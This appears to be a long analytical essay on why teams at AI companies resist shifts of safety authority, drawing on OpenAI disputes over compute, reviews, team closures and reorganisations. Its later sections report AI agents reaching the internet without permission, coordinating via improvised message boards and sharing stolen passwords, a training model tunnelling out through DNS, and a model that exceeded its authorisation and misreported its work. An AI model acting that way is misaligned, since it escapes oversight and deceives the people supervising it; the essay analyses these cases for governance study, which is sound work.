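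Employees who can leave have a further source of power, as OpenAI's board discovered during the staff revolt of November 2023. Milgrom and Roberts described an acquisition that illustrates how many staff a company can lose. In 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a distinct unit. Milgrom and Roberts thought this had probably happened because Tenneco intervened too much, through some mixture of misjudgement and internal lobbying.

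The power that comes from being hard to replace probably favours research over safety. Losing ten leading researchers will delay the next model, while losing ten safety researchers could even speed it up, at least until something goes wrong. Safety staff become harder to replace when a regulator, a major customer or the company's own framework requires work that only they can do. This is one reason a safety team would care so much about keeping a written requirement for its report.

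Rajan and Zingales argued that directors who only appoint and pay the top managers give up power they may need later. Directors should therefore also take an interest in who reports to whom and who deals with which clients. At an AI company, the equivalent would be who can see test results and who controls access to the models.

Their assumptions about money and equipment fit AI less well. When they were writing, they believed finance had become easy to get and a departing team could replace a company's physical assets. But the chips for training a leading AI model are scarce and extremely expensive, so researchers who leave usually need a rich investor or a job at a rival. This returns some power to whoever allocates the chips, though the founders of Anthropic did leave OpenAI and build a competitor.

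### Good reasons to object

Selfishness explains only part of the resistance. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman wrote in *The Limits of Organizational Change* that some people resist to protect their advantages, while others fear for standards of quality they care about or resent the burdens of change. At an AI company, the most serious objections to a transfer of safety authority concern expertise, speed, responsibility and the new holder's judgement.

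The team that holds safety authority often knows things that are hard to hand over. *Inside Organizations* (2009), a survey of economic theories of how firms work internally, discusses relational contracts, which are agreements that depend too much on the parties' circumstances to be written down. A safety engineer and a training lead may have such an agreement about which odd results justify a phone call at night. A new office would inherit the written procedure but not the unwritten agreement. People also have less reason to keep learning about decisions they no longer make.

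One central office would apply the same standard to every model, and this advantage is the usual argument for centralising safety decisions. But Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek showed that leaving decisions with separate divisions can work better than centralising them, even when coordination is extremely important. To justify the move, a company would need to show that its teams' standards differ, and that the differences do more harm than losing the teams' local knowledge would.

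Speed matters most when something is going wrong. A committee that meets weekly can't keep to OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm, so an engineer on duty would be right to oppose giving that committee the power to pause. The same objection is much weaker for a release, because nobody is in danger if the model comes out a week later, and the safety staff may need the extra week.

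Moving or sharing authority can also leave nobody clearly responsible. After a company adds a second approval, the research team may assume that the safety team will catch any mistakes, while the safety team assumes that the research team has already checked. Aghion and Tirole showed that when several principals share the benefit of checking a project, they tend to free-ride on one another and check less. More checkers can still improve supervision if checking thoroughly would take one person a great deal of effort. This objection is strongest when the proposal doesn't say who is responsible for a missed danger.

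A team may resist because whoever takes over the authority might use it less well. Milgrom and Roberts observed that managers intervene too often partly because they see intervening as their job. A new safety office might hold up harmless models to prove it is needed, and a product manager with the same authority might approve dangerous ones to meet a sales target. Past decisions can help settle these doubts if someone recorded which warnings turned out to be right and which turned out to be wrong.

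### Safety teams have the same motives

Like product and research teams, safety teams want staff, computing power, interesting work and promotions. If a company proposes to let an outside laboratory judge its test results, the safety team may object that outsiders don't know the models, the process will take longer, nobody will know who is responsible and the laboratory has poor judgement. A product team could make the same four objections, almost word for word, to giving the safety team a veto.

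Executives resist too. The research review *Understanding and Addressing Resistance to Organizational Change* cites work on "institutional resistance", in which decision makers reject, refuse to implement or dismantle proposals for change. A chief executive might praise independent oversight but refuse to give the board its own technical staff.

Even insiders often can't separate these motives. Milgrom and Roberts compared the problem to that of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending. Congress can't tell how far a request comes from rivalry between the services, personal ambition or genuine concern for national security. Similarly, a head of safety who sincerely believes that her team prevents disasters will also believe that it needs more people.

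Checking a team's objection is more useful than checking its motive. If a team predicts that a transfer will delay decisions by three weeks, the company can try the transfer on a few minor models and measure the delay. It can also check whether the team raised the same objection when it gained authority itself. A product head deserves some scepticism if they complain that a safety veto blurs responsibility but didn't raise that concern when they gained a seat on the safety committee. The same applies to a head of safety who does the equivalent.

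Safety and product teams can have similar motives for keeping too much authority, but the resulting mistakes are not equally serious. When a safety team does so, the company loses time and revenue, and customers wait longer for a useful product. A product team's mistake may harm people who never agreed to the risk. The economic models omit this difference because they include only gains and losses within the organisation.

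Much of the resistance also depends on who would receive the authority. Aghion and Tirole remarked that employees are willing to give up authority to managers they trust. A safety team might hand its veto to one executive without much complaint but fight the same transfer to another.

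## How do teams keep authority and resources in practice?

A team can usually keep its authority without openly refusing to transfer it. It can withhold computing power the new holder needs, launch a product without the required review, leave too little time for tests, or argue that a rule doesn't apply. Executives can also limit what the board hears, or set up a second body alongside the new holder.

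Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, because a lawsuit and several public resignations exposed its disputes. Other companies may have had similar disputes that stayed private. Each of these things can also happen without scheming, when chips run short, executives honestly disagree about which research is useful, or people overlook procedures.

### Refusing resources: the Superalignment team

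In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. The plan depended on this computing power because the team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale.

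OpenAI's 20% promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. The promise also didn't specify how much the team would get each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

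The choice makes a large difference. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and the number doubled every year after that (these figures are invented). The table shows how many chips it would owe to alignment research, with the share of all its chips in brackets.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
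| 5% each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) |

Under the last interpretation, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the fourth year, which began in July 2026, when the team had already been gone for two years.

In practice the team got its computing power from the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that leadership routinely turned these requests down, although the team never had close to 20%. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model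 supervised a stronger one, but a source said it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share of computing power at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also quotes his view that far more of the company's effort should go into security, monitoring and other preparation for the next models. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, and said it was redistributing the work across the company. Fortune (2024) reported that by August at least eight more researchers who had worked on the safety of future AI had left.

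OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They proposed relying more on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling later ones. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the refused requests.

### Was it politics?

The political explanation centres on Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after this. A sixth said they had existed from the beginning, which would rule out revenge as the original cause. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse once the team had no powerful advocate.

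Scarcity is also a plausible cause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company with a fixed amount of computing power, where any extra share for safety has to come from customers or from research on better models. OpenAI was short of chips for both. To tell scarcity from hostility, one would need to know how often leadership refused flex requests from other research teams. If it refused most of them, the safety team wasn't treated unusually. Kahn's report doesn't include that comparison.

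But scarcity explains the refusal of extra capacity better than it explains the missing 20%, because OpenAI knew that chips were scarce when it made the promise. Gan's simulations count against the possible defence that no company can sensibly fix a research budget four years ahead. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how well safety research would work did little harm, unless the research also made models more capable. That exception may matter, since some alignment methods make models more useful.

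Altman may also have doubted the value of the team's work. In a New Yorker interview summarised by Tech Brew, he said his outlook did not match much traditional AI-safety work, and the reply to Leike suggested a similar view. An executive with that view could turn the requests down in good faith. He could also have announced that the company had changed its mind about the promise, but OpenAI did not.

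Strong evidence shows that the team received much less than most readers of the announcement would have expected. The evidence on whether OpenAI broke the promise as written is weaker, and the evidence on OpenAI's motive is the weakest.

### What companies spend on safety now

Outsiders still have few figures on the resources that go to safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research during a sample week in July. The share was 12% within research carried out by AI, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

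This 6% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 20%, because Anthropic measured one week of research computing, while OpenAI promised a share of all the computing it had secured by a certain date. The 6% also depends on what counts as safety. Anthropic classed computing that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, and so called its figures conservative. If such work made up 10% of the total, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

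Anthropic chose both the week and the categories. A team that wanted to protect its budget could relabel a project more easily than it could get more chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures like this one. They would be most useful if they could challenge how Anthropic classifies its projects as well as check the arithmetic. Relabelling would also be a problem for the AI Futures Project's proposal, which Gan cites, to guarantee safety research a minimum share of computing power.

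Gan's model also helps predict who will object to giving safety a larger share. If finishing the current push for more capable AI would greatly improve customers' services, it is better to take the chips from customers, so the objections should come mainly from product teams. If finishing would add less, it makes sense to take some from capability research too. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under milder assumptions. Those numbers depend heavily on the assumptions and are not forecasts. The more useful finding here is that cutting capability research as well improved the result by less than one percentage point. A head of research who wants the computing power to come from the product team may therefore have a sound argument as well as a selfish motive.

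Figures on staff are rougher. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 opinion column in Mint, reports an estimate by the London firm Glass.ai, which identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, so it will have missed staff who don't describe their work online, but it also counted temporary fellows and participants in bug-reporting programmes.

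OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered its own number. Anthropic said 119 was far too low a count of its safety staff because all its key teams did safety work. This is plausible, since an engineer who spends most of her week making a model harder to misuse may have the same job title as a colleague who makes it faster. But outsiders cannot check the claim, which makes it convenient for Anthropic.

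### Going around a review: GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was also supposed to review Microsoft's releases of powerful models. In 2022 Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it.

Several people have confirmed the main facts. Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI on preparing for highly capable AI, described the incident under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) had already told California's leaders in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that the early use in India directly violated OpenAI's safety procedures, though they mentioned neither Microsoft nor the board. All three were critics of OpenAI, and the letter argued for a law that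 OpenAI opposed. Microsoft had the opposite interest, so its admission is the best evidence. It first denied the account to the New York Times, then confirmed in June 2024 that it had run small trials without the board's prior review.

It is much less clear why Microsoft skipped the board's review. Its staff may have wanted to avoid a delay, or they may equally have thought of a small trial as an experiment that didn't need the approval a launch would. Nobody has published an email or testimony that settles this. The arrangement also made it easy to skip the review by mistake, because Microsoft already had the model and the board could review a trial only if somebody told it. If the board had controlled access to the model, engineers could not have skipped the review, either by accident or on purpose.

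Campbell testified that this version of GPT-4 was not a huge risk in itself. She worried about the precedent, because staff who get used to skipping a review for harmless models may skip it for a dangerous one.

### Narrowing what a review covers

A team can avoid a review without breaking any rule by establishing that the rule doesn't apply. OpenAI did this openly with GPT-4.1, which it did not count as a frontier model. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because a committee that had to review every small update would have no time for the important ones.

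An earlier dispute at OpenAI was about whether a new GPT model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. In a video deposition made public in 2026 through Musk's lawsuit, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to. Asked whether she understood this to be true, she said no, and that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

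If Murati's account is right, the model could have skipped the review had she not checked, and no one would have had to overrule the board. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, but only second-hand evidence of what the lawyers thought. Legal advice also changes easily as people pass it on. A lawyer may say that an agreement probably doesn't require a review, and an executive may remember this as a decision that none is needed. Murati didn't present the episode as a fight over safety, and she called her criticism entirely a matter of management. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her broader complaint that Altman told different people opposite things. She has since founded a rival AI company.

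Murati's part in both disputes makes it hard to divide OpenAI into a safety camp and a product camp. She reportedly helped turn down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, but she says she also checked a claim that would have let a model avoid a safety review.

### Shortening the time for tests

A launch date can weaken a safety review by shortening it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed their tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

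OpenAI attributed the faster testing partly to automation, and a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight. But automation may not replace the weeks a curious expert spends trying things the standard questions don't cover. One tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A company could find out how much the shorter schedule misses by letting testers continue after launch and counting the serious problems they find in the following weeks. If they keep finding none, the safety team's demand for more time deserves less weight.

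Commercial pressure is enough to explain a short deadline, even if nobody planned to weaken the safety team, but the result for the testers is much the same either way.

### Controlling what decision-makers see

A board can't object to a plan it hasn't heard about. Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman in 2023, testified that the board had little confidence in the information it received from management. TechCrunch reported that Altman had not told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT. It also reported that he lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Helen Toner, a board member who had published a paper implicitly criticising OpenAI's safety policy.

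The ChatGPT case has a fairly innocent explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and hardly anyone there expected it to become so popular, so management could have misjudged which launches the board would want to hear about. The allegation about Toner is harder to explain as an oversight, because it concerns who would sit on the board.

McCauley was on the losing side of this conflict, which is a reason to treat her account with some caution. TechCrunch lists the trial in India among the warning signs that led to Altman's firing. OpenAI, summarizing a law firm's investigation, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and said concerns about product safety had not caused it. Outsiders can't check either account against the evidence because, as Tech Brew noted, the investigation produced no written report.

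### Setting up a parallel body

Executives who don't want to abolish a safety body can create another alongside it. Eleven days after Leike announced his resignation, OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. Altman was one of the four directors on the committee. Critics could reasonably object that he was helping to review his own management. He left the committee that September.

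This is weak evidence of a manoeuvre. The committee reviewed the company's procedures, so it did not take over the Superalignment team's research on future systems. The board also had an obvious reason to look more closely at safety, because the company had just lost two prominent safety researchers. The committee would be more suspicious if it had been given a decision that an existing group already made, and if its members had been easier to persuade than that group.

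Overlap between review bodies can cause problems even when nobody intends it. In late 2023, OpenAI had both the joint board with Microsoft and its new Safety Advisory Group (SAG). With two reviewers, a product team may be able to choose the more lenient one, or tell each that the other has already looked at the model.

### What interviews with staff add

People in responsible-AI jobs work on problems such as discrimination and privacy, and often have to persuade product teams to change their plans. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) held 26 semi-structured interviews with people in these jobs from 19 organisations on four continents. Interviewees at many companies described similar obstacles, including unclear accountability and badly matched incentives, and said that their companies often acted only under outside pressure.

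For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners and described three obstacles they faced. Product launches took priority, ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships staff relied on. Because formal support was weak, people who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

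All of these obstacles can arise without anyone opposing the safety team. A reorganisation meant to save money can leave a safety specialist without the one product manager who always returned her calls, and a bonus tied to user growth will discourage employees from delaying launches even if they all care about safety. The interviews suggest that much of what looks like resistance is the normal operation of a company organised around launches.

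Both studies are limited because the researchers mostly heard from staff who wanted change. A product manager might have described some of the same episodes as vague requests that arrived a week before launch. The studies also predate most of the current arguments about catastrophic risk. More recent accounts come from individuals who chose to speak when they left. When Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", Mint reported. Such statements can show that a problem exists somewhere, but not how common it is.

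### When safety staff defend their own territory

Safety staff also protected their own position in these disputes. The Superalignment team's supply of chips depended partly on Sutskever, a cofounder who could argue for it. Economists call this influence activity, and another research team without such an advocate may have lost chips to his. His lobbying could still have been good for the company if the work was as important as OpenAI had announced.

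The dispute over the 20% was also about whether the computing power belonged to one team. OpenAI had pledged it to the problem of controlling very intelligent AI, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". The complaints that reached the press treated it as the Superalignment team's own budget. If another department had used chips to make current models more honest, OpenAI could have argued that this counted toward the pledge, and the Superalignment team had an interest in saying that it didn't. The team also had a sound argument for saying so, because a company that can count almost any work on its products as alignment can keep such a promise without changing anything.

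When OpenAI disbanded a safety team, it moved the researchers into its wider research division. Critics saw this as a sign that the company wasn't serious about safety. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical but also saw possible advantages in integrating the researchers. A separate safety team can insist on its independence because it needs to be free to criticise, or because its leaders don't want to share their staff.

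Campbell's objection to the trial in India was also a defence of jurisdiction, since she did not think the model very dangerous. Precedent was a good reason to object, but it would justify almost any review, however pointless. A safety board that invokes precedent should be able to name the kinds of model it would let through without a review.

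## Does a safety team have more power inside research or apart from it?

Safety staff inside the research department usually have more influence over how a model turns out, while those who report elsewhere are better placed to stop the model. Which matters more depends largely on whether researchers would be glad to fix the worst problems. OpenAI has moved its safety teams closer to research, most recently in July 2026, but events since then don't clearly favour either arrangement.

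### The case for working inside research

The people who train a model usually see the first signs of trouble. Suppose a model starts cheating on coding exercises in its second week of training. A safety researcher at the next desk hears about it that afternoon, and a small change to how the training rewards the model may fix it. If a separate safety team finds the cheating three months later, the company may have to repeat much of the training, and it will be tempted to add a filter instead.

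In one case OpenAI has described, its staff noticed that a model built for long tasks became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. They trained it to retain those instructions, and it then kept to its limits for longer. OpenAI also turned failures from internal use into tests, and found that models that improved on them behaved more safely in production. This is the company's account of its own success, but the mechanism is plausible. A separate department could have written the tests, but it would have needed the researchers' help to retrain the model.

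Working inside research has informal advantages too. Researchers are more likely to mention something odd that they only half understand to a colleague than to an inspector. A safety specialist who has trained large models can also tell when a fix that a researcher calls impossible would just be tedious.

### The case for staying apart

Suppose Larch's head of safety thinks the model needs six more weeks of work. If she reports to the head of research, she has to persuade him first, and he has already promised the model to the chief executive. He also decides whether her objection goes any further. He could honestly get this wrong, because he has believed in the model for a year and most test results that look worrying have an innocent explanation that he will find convincing.

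After losing two such arguments, she will probably not start another. Outsiders would then see a safety team and a research team that get along well. An absence of conflict is therefore poor evidence that the arrangement works.

People who work closely together can also make the same mistake. If one group designs both the training that discourages cheating and the test for it, a single wrong assumption can undermine both. Economists have studied these problems in banks, where risk managers may answer to the executives whose lending they check.

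To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a company's models develop 100 serious problems over several years. A team inside research finds 80 of them and gets 50 fixed early, when fixes take little work. Fixing the other 30 would delay a launch, and the team gets only 10 of those fixed. A separate team starts late and finds only 50 problems. By then, fixing any of them would delay a launch, but the team gets 40 fixed.

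| Outcome | Team inside research | Separate team |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed early at little cost | 50 | 0 |
| Fixed at the price of a delay | 10 | 40 |
| Found, but executives release the model anyway | 20 | 10 |
| Never found | 20 | 50 |

The team inside research gets more problems fixed, 60 compared with 40, but the company also knowingly releases twice as many problems with that team. On these figures, a separate team is better only if the overruled warnings concern much worse dangers than the problems nobody found. That could well be true, since a deep flaw in a model's behaviour tends to take longer to fix than a shallow one, but nobody can confirm it because undiscovered problems can't be ranked.

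A company can also put safety researchers inside research and have a separate group judge the results. OpenAI's written rules partly provide for this, because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) draws its members from several departments. But the group relies on evidence from other teams, so it still matters whom those teams report to.

### Three closures at OpenAI

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI. The best known was Superalignment. When Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned, he wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

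Superalignment doesn't fit either side's argument well. It was a research team led by OpenAI's chief scientist, as supporters of integration recommend, but it still couldn't get the chips it wanted. Departures continued after it closed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained by August 2024. He thought those leaving were "individually giving up" without coordinating. Kokotajlo knew the staff well, but he was a public critic of OpenAI by then, and the figures are his estimate.

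The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Its economists went to work under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not say where the rest would go. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. Rosie Campbell, who later testified about the GPT-4 trial in India, left soon after and mentioned the team's closure in her farewell message.

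The Mission Alignment team was the smallest. OpenAI created it in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". He had left OpenAI by August.

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these teams had the right to approve or stop a model, so their closures are weak evidence about whether a separate team can block a launch. The closures do suggest that management can easily dissolve a team with no formal role in approving models, whether it works inside research or apart from it.

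### The merger of July 2026

The July 2026 reorganisation affected staff with more direct influence over releases. In a memo that Wired obtained, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that all safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

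Chen gave practical reasons. He said OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner after training, which had made coordination on safety harder than ever. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also quotes him as saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

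This is a good argument for integration, because a team that finds problems late becomes less useful as release cycles shorten. But short cycles also put more pressure on anyone who might cause a delay. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* singled out Chen's remark about the pace of training and objected to the new reporting line from Glaese to Chen. An objection from Jain would have to pass two people responsible for research before reaching the chief executive by the normal route.

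Two facts make the merger look less drastic. Glaese came from alignment, so the change could also be seen as giving a safety researcher more say over research. Whether she uses that influence to promote safety will depend partly on whether OpenAI judges her mainly by its models' capabilities or by their safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) also describes the merger as the second in under two years to put safety under a research lead, so Heidecke may have had less independence than his title suggested.

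It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger. Several other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer, including Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. But the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left too, so the safety departures alone don't show that the merger drove people out. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source said the company was overdue for a clear-out of underperforming leaders. The article also relays a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams had been "messy".

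### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards against this. On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the account that OpenAI was "streamlining" before selling shares to the public, and had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in separate teams.

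OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) covers both this statement and the original Financial Times story, which the newspaper did not withdraw.

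Neither side disputes that different people lead the work on different dangers, or that the work continues. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's denial did not contradict the reported division of work. The outlet had repeated the report before asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted that this was a mistake. The denial also named Jain as the person these leaders answer to, which OpenAI had not done before.

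The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February. He stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on the risks of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. In its statement, OpenAI didn't mention him or name a new overall head of Preparedness under Jain.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "disbanded". The Financial Times could reasonably say that the team is gone if three specialists share a boss but have separate staff and budgets, though OpenAI could reasonably say that the team has only been reorganised if they still plan their tests together and produce a joint judgement on each model. A list of who works for whom would settle most of this, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

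The practical question is who deals with a danger that spans two specialties. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were skilled at hacking and cooperated in ways nobody had authorised. A cyber specialist might have worried about the hacking and an alignment researcher about the cooperation. The Next Web argued that no single team now had the whole picture. This is probably too strong, because the SAG still reviews evidence from every category, and Jain presumably does too. But both would have to rely on what the specialists chose to send them.

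Critics also pointed out that OpenAI made the change within weeks of the attack. The merger can't have been a response, since Wired reported it on 10 July and OpenAI didn't connect its models to Hugging Face until 20 July. The changes to the Preparedness team came later, so the attack could have influenced them, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

### Early signs that went nowhere

The Hugging Face attack shows that noticing a problem early can achieve little by itself, which limits the value of integration if early notice is its main benefit. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or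 understand its significance. They had the affected server rebuilt, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and two days later they were sharing passwords for Hugging Face accounts.

OpenAI did not identify the team that saw the first signs, so it is unclear whether that team belonged to research or safety. Somebody close to the work noticed the problem more than six weeks before the attack, but the warning didn't reach anyone who both understood it and could act on it. A separate safety team might have done better if it had a duty to pass such reports upward, or worse if it had never heard about the message board.

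The merger can't have caused this, because the May warning and the decision not to run OpenAI's best monitors on these tests both came before it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's response did disrupt its researchers' work considerably. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and safety and alignment research was the first work to enter the new secure computing environments, as OpenAI announced on 18 August, while other projects had to wait. Supporters of integration would hope for this kind of priority. But the company had just suffered a very public failure, and safety staff may get their way more easily after one wherever they sit. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom and thought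 more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the possibility of resignations may have mattered more than where the safety staff sat in the company.

### The September pause

A second incident tested the merged organisation more directly. On 20 September a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, the model found that it could send messages out through the domain name system, which computers use to look up the addresses of websites. It used this gap to reach a public chatbot. It first checked the connection by asking for the capital of France. After getting the right answer, it sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for further ways to get onto the internet.

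OpenAI said the run took so long to stop because it failed to stop automatically after the alert and staff were then confused about whether they should stop it. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had promised clearer rules on who could stop a run. The delay is stronger evidence of a problem with OpenAI's procedures than of one with its reporting lines, because an independent safety engineer without clear instructions might have hesitated just as long.

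Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed a fix and tested its systems further. It also permanently abandoned the model involved, even though the training had already correctly penalised the behaviour. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

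The people who built the network controls had good reason to trust them, but a reviewer from outside the project would have been more likely to ask for proof. This modestly favours independence, though the reviewer would have needed enough technical knowledge to think of the domain name system.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. It was a different model from the one in the incident eight days earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and most public information about the tests comes from that story.

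OpenAI's safety team found that the model sometimes continued projects without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave users inaccurate accounts of its work, according to Mint. It also deceived people more than its predecessor did, according to Cyprus Mail, which cited the Journal. It had improved in other ways, and was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets hard.

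These findings may be connected, because a model that learns to keep going no matter what may also learn to keep going when it should ask. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. She added that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it gave to users.

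Jain publicly gave the reasons for the decision, but this doesn't show that she made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision was up to Sam Altman or someone he designated, and the news reports don't name the person who made it. Perhaps the safety team objected and Altman overruled research managers who wanted to launch. Or Glaese and Chen may have lost confidence in the model themselves, so that nobody needed overruling. The product staff could also have refused the model, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. Only the first explanation would show that safety staff can stop the people they report to.

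If the safety team's tests contributed to the cancellation, it counts against the claim that safety teams inside research can never stop a launch. Sensible critics of integration, however, claim only that such teams can't do so reliably. The episode also fits badly with the main promise of integration, which is that safety staff can shape a model early. Had they done so here, as Chen intended, OpenAI might have noticed the trade-off between persistence and obedience before the model was weeks from release. However, the merger was less than three months old, and much of the design may have predated it.

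### Why one cancellation proves so little

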